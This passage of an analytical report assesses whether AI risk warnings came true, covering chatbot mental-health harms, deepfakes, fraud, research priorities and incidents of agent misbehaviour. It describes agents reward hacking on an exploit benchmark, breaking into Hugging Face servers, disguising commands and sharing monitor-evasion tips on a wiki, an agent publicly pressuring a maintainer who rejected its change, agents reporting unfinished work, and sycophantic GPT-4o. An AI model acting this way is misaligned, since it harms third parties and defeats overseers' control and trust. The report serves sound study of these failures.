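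Many people might benefit from using chatbots for their mental health. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people surveyed use them this way. The surveys cover the general population in Germany and Britain but only existing chatbot users in the United States, which may explain some of the difference between the estimates. Many of those who use chatbots for their mental health would otherwise get no help or wait months for it.

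There is some experimental evidence that chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more after using a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than any of the evidence of harm. But doing better than a waiting list is a low standard, and a therapy chatbot is a different product from a general-purpose one. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* likewise finds possible benefits from purpose-built chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa, but calls the evidence preliminary.

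Safeguards can also do harm. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. According to Nolan, lawyers for the families suing the company had wanted more protection for children, but worried that suddenly losing access would harm young users who had become emotionally dependent.

If a chatbot prevented 2,000 deaths a year and caused 500, it would do more good than harm, but the 500 would still be worth preventing. The benefits are a strong argument against banning chatbots from discussing suicide at all, but they don't excuse companies from fixing the faults they can, such as the replies that encouraged self-harm in Moore's logs.

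### Fraud and sexual imagery

Sexual deepfakes link an AI system directly to a harm. Someone asks for an image of a real woman undressed, the system produces it, and the image is itself the injury, so nobody needs to know her medical history to identify the cause.

Grok is the clearest example. At the hourly rate that TIME cited, the chatbot would have made about 160,000 sexualised images a day. On 9 January 2026, Nolan reported that Elon Musk had restricted its image tools after a wave of non-consensual deepfakes of women and children. In September, a federal judge refused to pause women's proposed class action over such images or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

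The size of the harm from sexualised images is less certain than its cause. An hourly count of images doesn't measure the number of victims, because one woman may appear in hundreds of them and some may show nobody real. xAI could largely answer the remaining questions from its own records. To find out how many suicides ChatGPT has caused or prevented, however, OpenAI would need to know what would have happened to its users without ChatGPT.

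Fraud falls between the two. The victim's loss appears on a bank statement, and if the caller used a cloned voice, an AI system clearly played a part. But criminals ran romance scams and impersonated relatives long before they had voice-cloning software, so some victims would have lost their money anyway. The harm due to AI is the extra money criminals take because AI makes their lies more convincing or lets them reach more people. National fraud totals don't separate out this amount, and victims often can't tell whether a message or photograph came from a machine. Adding up the scams listed in incident databases doesn't give a figure for losses either.

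The victims of both fraud and sexual imagery are often not the users. A person who distrusts ChatGPT can stop using it, but a woman whose picture is online can't protect herself from Grok that way, because the user is the person harming her. Companies that judge a product by how it affects its customers will miss this harm.

### Tests with ordinary, vulnerable users

Researchers can ask a model the questions that ordinary people ask and judge whether the answers would be safe for a particular person to follow. This lets them study risks to users without staging an attack or waiting for somebody to get hurt. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried this with advice on health and money in *Safe for Whom?*

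The researchers used about 2,700 Reddit posts to write questions that anyone might ask, six on each of eight themes, such as managing debt. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the clients.

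Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with the client's profile provided. The answers were the same both times, so any difference in scores came from the profile.

| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, health advice | 5 | 4 (moderately safe) |
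| Medium, financial advice | 5 | About the same |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

An average over all users would hide lower scores among highly vulnerable users. If 5% of users were highly vulnerable and everyone else got answers that scored 5, the average would still be 4.9.

People often say something about themselves when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts either by what ordinary users said they would mention or by what the professionals thought mattered most. The two lists were much alike, so the choice made little difference. With more facts in the question, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than the scores from a judge who had not seen the profile.

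The weakest part of the study is its use of o3 as the judge. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against those of human experts, and o3 might mark down any answer after reading about a poor, sick and lonely client. The second experiment offers some reassurance, because scores rose when the models had more information. The size of the gap remains doubtful, and the clients do not represent real users, because there were only three profiles at each level of vulnerability for each theme. The study also measures the quality of advice rather than whether it caused harm, and a person with heavy debts may ignore an unsuitable answer.

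Within those limits, the method can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, and without researchers trying to trick the model.

Its biggest gap is that each test consists of one question and one answer, whereas the people in Moore's logs developed problems over the course of thousands of messages. *DelusionEval* (2026) calls for tests based on long conversations that reflect the way vulnerable people use chatbots. Such conversations are hard to get because they are private and the companies hold most of them. Kempermann and colleagues suggested that if the European Union classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under its Digital Services Act, approved researchers could ask to see records of individual users' conversations.

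## Have the risks shown in tests turned up in the real world?

A test result becomes a prediction when somebody says the same behaviour will appear in ordinary use. Anthropic came close to saying so in June 2025, when it called its blackmail study an early warning about AI agents. Enough time has passed to check some warnings of this kind, but only roughly, because few included a date or a probability. A fair assessment also has to include harms that arrived with little warning.

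### A search for scheming on X

Until recently, nearly all the evidence of scheming came from experiments. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for it in ordinary use. People often post screenshots when a chatbot or coding agent does something alarming, so the researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from X, dated between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or shock. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of these from 0 to 9. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

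The monthly number rose from 65 at the start to 319 at the end, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of scheming can't explain the whole rise. The researchers found no catastrophe, and most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse.

Scheming has to be both covert and misaligned, but the researchers counted "scheming-related" incidents, which need only one of the two elements. An agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify. The scores also matter a good deal:

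| Score | What the score requires | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, of minor behaviour or of doubtful credibility | 516 | 74% |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 | 22% |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 | 4% |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 | 0.1% |
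| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 | 0% |

A threshold of 6 would have given 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30. Two people graded 52 posts by hand, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict slightly more than they had agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the scoring in general, but 52 posts are too few to tell how many of the 516 borderline incidents should have scored just below the threshold.

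Selection affects the count in both directions. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues say, because an incident reaches X only if a user notices it, thinks it worth posting and is free to share it. Programmers and AI enthusiasts are over-represented, and dramatic stories are more likely to appear than dull ones. Dividing 698 by 183,420 does not give a rate of misbehaviour, because the researchers could not know how many sessions the posts came from.

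The growth in incidents has the same problem. During those five months, companies released a string of more capable agents, and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running them, came out in November. Incidents grew 4.9-fold, so incidents per use more than doubled if the use of agents doubled, stayed about level if it grew fivefold, and roughly halved if it grew tenfold. The 1.7-fold figure doesn't help because it measures growth in posts about scheming, not in the use of agents. The researchers accept that they can't separate these causes.

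Some of the incidents look like mistakes. A Google coding tool, told to clear a cache, deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs, and nothing in the account suggests a hidden aim. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that incompetence may explain the worst losses in their collection better than scheming does. Other incidents are harder to explain as mistakes. One agent, after its operator revoked its access to the chat service Discord, took over another agent's account and kept posting.

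A few cases rely on the AI's own confession. In one, an agent "admitted" that it had recommended a design because the design kept it in charge, but it said this only after the user challenged it. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, presumably including users who accuse them of something, so such an admission is poor evidence of motive.

There is still evidence that agents outside the laboratory have ignored orders to stop, worked around restrictions and reported work they had not done. Critics can no longer say that only contrived tests produce these behaviours. The search found no case of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or of a model faking good behaviour to avoid retraining, but the researchers think both are specific to testing and training.

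### The agent and the maintainer

In the highest-scoring incident, the only one to score 8, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. After the project rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such a post.

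This is the closest case in the collection to the blackmail of Kyle. A named person was keeping an agent from its goal, and the agent put personal pressure on him. Nobody had written a script to provoke it, and the agent could have moved on to other work. In that respect it is better evidence than the blackmail test, although outsiders have only the owner's account of how the agent was set up.

The case also did not meet the researchers' definition of scheming. They classify it as misalignment without covertness because the agent posted its attack publicly.

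### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case so far started as a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task an agent has to exploit a specific weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it had switched off safeguards that are present in the versions its customers use. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

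Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They also got onto the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which reached the company's servers between 11 and 13 July.

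The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board, so they did not need to attack anyone. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find information about the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

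OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories along with some internal data. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. The programmer Willison (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* how Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. The staff had to switch to an open-weight model on their own machines.

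OpenAI faced consequences too. It paused some training of models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alarm led responders to similar activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. It later calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

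The outside review had limits. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had so many transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who pointed out that such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. METR acknowledges that it was conscious of not wanting to deter companies from inviting reviewers, but it stands by its conclusions. The report is still unflattering to OpenAI. The reviewers found that in about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had disguised some of their commands, on a small scale, while looking for ways to fool the scorer.

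### A warning borne out, or a model trying too hard?

Experts disagreed about whether the system had "gone rogue". "It's not gone rogue," Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker. He thought the system had done what it was asked, but had cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for a cyber operation.

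Much of the evidence supports Woodward. The big projects on the message board were different ways of trying to pass ExploitGym. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. About a decade ago, OpenAI described a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI found that more elaborate cheating increased while it was training the models behind the incident, and that the training sometimes rewarded it. A model can do all of this without trying to survive or gain power.

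But Woodward leaves out some of what the agents wrote. Several noted that Hugging Face lay outside their task and carried on anyway, while others refused to take part. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some agents abandoned their own tasks, or risked failing them, to get information for the group. That is odd behaviour for an agent trying only to raise its own score. OpenAI says it had trained its models to work in teams on shared tasks, and that the habit carried over to agents it meant to keep apart.

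The incident bore out warnings that agents would break rules and deceive their graders to reach a goal, and it harmed a real company. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will protect themselves or pursue lasting aims of their own. The blackmail and sabotage tests had shown models overriding instructions, but they gave no indication that a thousand agents would organise themselves. Research on reward hacking, such as the case of a simulated boat that went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing its race, was a better forecast of what happened.

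The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the main fault is excessive persistence, developers can reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI now says it is doing. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the danger to ordinary ChatGPT users but much stronger evidence about AI laboratories, where testing without safeguards is routine.

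### The disclosures that followed

More cases came out over the next two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. On 28 July, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" by agents in a routine test.

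In September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a largely dormant German programming wiki. According to Nolan, outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent pointed the others to a backup. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story.

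On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases from training and testing. In *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, Kanchwala lists hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online, and says the models were unreleased. These cases suggest that the behaviour in July was not a one-off, though they came from the same company and possibly from related models.

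Google's disclosure two days later is weaker evidence. In a test in May, Gemini was assigned to break into a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini got into three real companies' systems, by guessing passwords in one case and using login details it found online in the others. It stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Google called this "mistaken identity" and not misalignment, according to *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). That seems mostly fair, since Gemini thought it was attacking its assigned target and then stopped, whereas some of OpenAI's agents had noted that they were out of bounds and kept going. The description also suits Google, which said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked.

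The disclosures from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not four independent confirmations. Irregular, the testing firm that ran Google's test, told Sabin that the same security faults had led to similar incidents with other companies' models. The agents could get online because somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic likewise blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner for its failure to monitor for this kind of problem, according to the technology site CTech. Some of the events announced in August and September were months old, and companies had started looking harder, so the cluster of announcements doesn't show a sudden rise in misbehaviour.

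Evidence from ordinary work is less dramatic. Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks, and Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the incidents flagged so far involved agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively.

### Sycophancy, which few people put at the top of the list

Researchers had measured sycophancy well before it became a public problem. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a description of the user's opinions and then asked them questions. On philosophy and on research about language models, the largest models gave the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. A year later, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, reported the same tendency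 in five leading assistants and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A company that trains its model on users' approval should therefore expect more flattery.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training. The new version praised bad ideas and, according to OpenAI, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

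In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. A few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the checks before release included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the other test results looked good and users in a small trial liked it.

Ten days before the update, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it tracks. The three main categories were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Leaving sycophancy off a list of potential catastrophes was reasonable, but no other part of the release process caught it. Lawyers for several families now blame the same trait for deaths and delusions, though no court has yet ruled on those claims.

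The laboratory tests were right in this case, though critics usually complain that such tests exaggerate the risks. Anyone could have repeated them on the new model before its release, at little expense.

### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, based on a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It cited AI-generated content and the many elections due in that period. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a deepfake of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary.

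Studies of the 2024 elections found much less AI deception than people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intention to deceive in 39 of 78 cases from around the world. Some politicians, for instance, had used AI to translate their own speeches. They judged that most of the deceptive items would have been cheap to make without AI. Stockwell (2024), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute, counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the French and European ones. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

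None of these studies measured votes. A count of viral fakes can't rule out a small effect in a close race, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms. But forecasters predicted a large effect, which should have been easier to find. On present evidence, the warning about elections was a false alarm, but deepfake tools did spread much as forecasters expected, and people used them to make sexual images and commit fraud.

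### Keeping score

| | Harm followed | No such harm found so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Prominent warning** | Agents that break rules to reach a goal, as at Hugging Face | Deepfakes that decide an election; a catastrophe caused by a scheming model |
| **Little attention beforehand** | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Nobody keeps a list |

The four dangers in the table are far too few to give a success rate. Arguably two of them have turned up, but even if the four were a random sample, the Wilson interval for the true rate would run from 15% to 85%. They aren't a random sample, since people remember the famous ones. The warning about catastrophe also has no deadline, so it can't have failed yet.

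Tests may still be a better guide to how a model behaves than to what people will manage to do with it, though a handful of cases can only suggest this, not establish it. The warnings about sycophancy and reward hacking concerned model behaviour, which researchers could observe directly. The election forecast also depended on how voters would respond, and it was wrong. Forecasters in the 2025 biology trial were wrong too, expecting far too much of novices with AI.

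Even a much longer record would be hard to interpret, because people act on warnings. Suppose experts give ten warnings and harm follows four of them, so they appear to have been right 40% of the time. If precautions prevented harm in three of the other six cases, the experts were right about seven of the ten. But the record wouldn't distinguish those three cases from false alarms, because no harm occurred in either.

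The elections illustrate this. Twenty technology companies agreed in February 2024 to act against deceptive election content, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. These measures may have helped, but they probably don't account for the whole result, since anyone ChatGPT refused could try another tool. The blackmail warning may become impossible to judge for the same reason. Anthropic changed its training after the study, and Claude Opus 4.5 then scored zero on the tests. If no Claude agent ever blackmails a manager, that could be because the danger was imaginary or because the new training worked.

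Comparing systems that have a precaution with systems that lack it can partly settle such arguments. OpenAI found a hundredfold difference in this way. For more such comparisons, companies would have to keep running powerful models with the safeguards off, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

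## Where does research effort go, and do warnings about the future crowd out present harms?

OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before releasing an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT more flattering, although researchers had published suitable tests years earlier. Critics of AI safety research argue that such gaps are part of a pattern in which the field works on imagined catastrophes and neglects the people whom AI systems are already harming. Anyone can check where the effort goes by counting papers and grants. Showing that warnings about the future cause the neglect is much harder, because research on both kinds of harm can grow at once.

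### What conference papers study

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, has the largest count. It covers the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers into AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and everything else. A later version of the model reread the 8,374 ethics and safety papers and removed those in which the subject was only a minor topic, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. It also recorded what evidence the remaining papers used.

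Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. It overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers in 2025. The two fields also work very differently:

| What the abstract describes | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics, such as a benchmark score | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
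| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| An audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Any harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Silva and Oduro focus mainly on racism against Black people. No safety abstract in their collection names Black communities, and only eight mention race. Several papers found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, but these papers count as ethics even though the filters are a safety measure. Silva and Oduro conclude that people call a harm a catastrophe or a bias according to who suffers it, not how severe it is.

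Few of the safety papers are about catastrophes either. Nearly three quarters concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers (1.3%) deal with scheming, the control of untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. A typical safety paper at these conferences is a technical study of a model that mentions neither extinction nor suicide.

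The figure of 28 understates the work on extreme risks because it leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, such as the blackmail study Anthropic published on its own website. Still, the field's main conferences are not preoccupied with doomsday scenarios, despite what some critics believe, though those critics are right that its researchers seldom study users.

### How much depends on the definitions

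Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. They defined safety as work on understanding very capable models, giving them the right goals, preventing people from misusing them or losing control of them, and on catastrophic risk generally. A study of chatbots that worsen users' delusions would fit most naturally under ethics. The contrast between 11% and 78% therefore comes partly from the definitions, because the model sorted papers about harm to people into ethics and then checked which papers mention such harm.

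One coding rule widens the gap because an abstract that refers only to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning harm to people. A paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore count as unrelated to human harm.

Silva and Oduro recognise the circularity for race and add measures that don't depend on how a paper was classed. For example, they checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focus on race and found that only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. This supports their argument about race, but it doesn't fix the comparison between 11% and 78%.

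The definitions also affect the growth figures. An attack on a narrow image-recognition system counts as reliability research, while a similar attack on a language model counts as safety. Someone who studied attacks on image recognition in 2020 and on language models in 2025 would be counted as having moved into safety, even though their interests had barely changed. Many researchers probably made this switch as language models took over the field.

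*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences, using a broader definition of safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's model gave only 27% the same label and classified 63% as reliability or general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. The 6.4% therefore covers only one narrow kind of safety research, and a broader definition would give a larger figure.

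Combining the two classes removes the problem of where to draw the line between them. By Silva and Oduro's percentages, about 17 safety papers and 203 ethics papers drew on deployed systems, which is 220 out of 6,408, or 3.4%. Abstracts leave things out, so the true share may be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion that researchers in both fields rarely study AI systems in use. That conclusion is more useful for setting priorities than the contrast between the fields.

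### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap by comparing what companies and universities publish. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release.

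They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These topics appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Only about 22 papers dealt with sycophancy, persuasion and similar effects on behaviour. None of those covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots, although Character.AI had offered its companions for more than two years.

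The 4% sounds worse than it is, partly because it is a share of all research on generative AI. Safety and reliability work of every kind made up only 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words, such as a study of suicidal users that doesn't mention "persuasion" or "addictive". The data end before the Raines' lawsuit and OpenAI's publication of its estimates of distress among users, so some of the gap may have closed.

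Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and ideology. A company that documents harm from its own product may be creating evidence for lawsuits against it. The ideology is a concern with existential risk, which locates the danger in the model itself and so draws attention away from how people use it.

They also describe a third obstacle, access to data, which may explain more than either of the other two. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a benchmark on it, but only the company that runs a chatbot can see what millions of users typed and what it replied. Lack of access can explain why universities did little better than companies, which commercial caution can't, since universities have no chatbot to defend.

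Companies also have more influence on the field per paper than universities do. Other researchers cited the average company paper 78 times and the average university paper 22 times. If companies neglect a topic, they leave a larger gap in the research than a university would.

### Risks that experts name and incidents that journalists report

Counting papers shows what researchers work on. Rao and colleagues instead compared the risks that developers and researchers name with the AI Incident Database. They took the developers' risks from model documentation on Hugging Face and the researchers' from an MIT repository that lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks.

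| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' listed risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias, toxic content and technical failures make up the rest of each column, including 81% of developers' mentions and 51% of incidents.

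Developers do neglect malicious use, as Rao and colleagues complain. One developer accurately warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces" but did not mention fraud, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. Researchers come much closer to matching the incident record on malicious use, at 17% against 22% of incidents, and their larger gap is in misinformation.

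Neither of the first two columns measures effort. A few popular templates may have shaped the developers' column, because 96% of the risk sections in the documentation were exact copies of another section, and Rao and colleagues included the copies in their counts. The researchers' column counts entries in lists, not the papers written about each risk.

Dividing research money in proportion to incidents would also be a mistake. The incident database reflects what journalists choose to report, and a small fraud counts as much as a death in its shares. Even with a perfect record, the value of research depends on how much harm it could prevent. Suppose that scams make up 200 of every 1,000 incidents and some rarer fault makes up 20, all equally serious. A project that prevents 1% of the scams would prevent two incidents, while one that prevents 30% of the rarer incidents would prevent six. Banks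 and police may be better placed than AI researchers to reduce scams, in which case the large number of scams is a reason to fund banks and police.

A research programme may take years, so one designed around this year's incidents may produce answers about models that nobody uses any more. If a programme succeeds, the incidents it targets become rarer, and a funder who sets budgets by incident count would then cut the work that was preventing them.

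Overreliance is more than three times as common in the researchers' frameworks as in the incidents. Rao and colleagues defend this attention as forward-looking, since slow harms seldom make the news. They may well be right, but the same argument could justify attention to any risk that never materialises. Researchers who rely on it need other evidence that the harm is coming, such as surveys that follow the same users for several years.

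A mismatch between developers' warnings and the incident record is most useful as a reason to ask for an explanation. If developers give 4% of their warnings to a problem behind more than a fifth of incidents, they ought to be able to explain why.

### What company safety frameworks cover

Many leading AI companies publish a framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model that systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for housing or jobs would not trigger any of their safeguards.

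They identify two exceptions. The framework of the chip maker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, includes harm in "ordinary, non-malicious use", such as discriminatory outcomes, in its framework. Both examples show that companies can include everyday harms in their frameworks.

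Most companies leave harms such as discrimination and emotional dependence out of their safety frameworks for a practical reason. The frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, which testers can check before release. These harms come in degrees, and often appear only when particular people use a product over time. Companies also do safety work outside their frameworks. OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, although distress was not among the main categories of the framework it adopted in April 2025. But promises made outside a framework may be easier to set aside when a release date is near, because nobody has stated in advance what result would stop the release.

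Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks shape research too, by determining which tests get built and therefore what research can get funded and published. Their own figures give this little support, because biological risk, dangerous capabilities and scheming are central to the frameworks but hardly any conference papers covered them. The frameworks may have more influence on the tests that companies run or commission, many of which are never presented at a conference.

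### Public attention

The claim that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm became common in 2023, when the open letters about AI risk were published. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". People who make this claim may mean that such talk takes up public attention, research money or politicians' time. Research money spent on future risks can't also be spent on present harms, but a person can worry about both.

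Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw public attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, another about immediate risks, and a third about benefits. Participants in these groups read five news headlines with their opening lines, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real articles in the style of the New York Times. A control group read nothing.

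The researchers then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If warnings about extinction distract people from immediate risks, those who had just read such warnings should rate these risks lower than the control group did.

| What people rated about immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about existential risk | Significant after correction? |
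|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Their likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not (p = 0.051) |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% level, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

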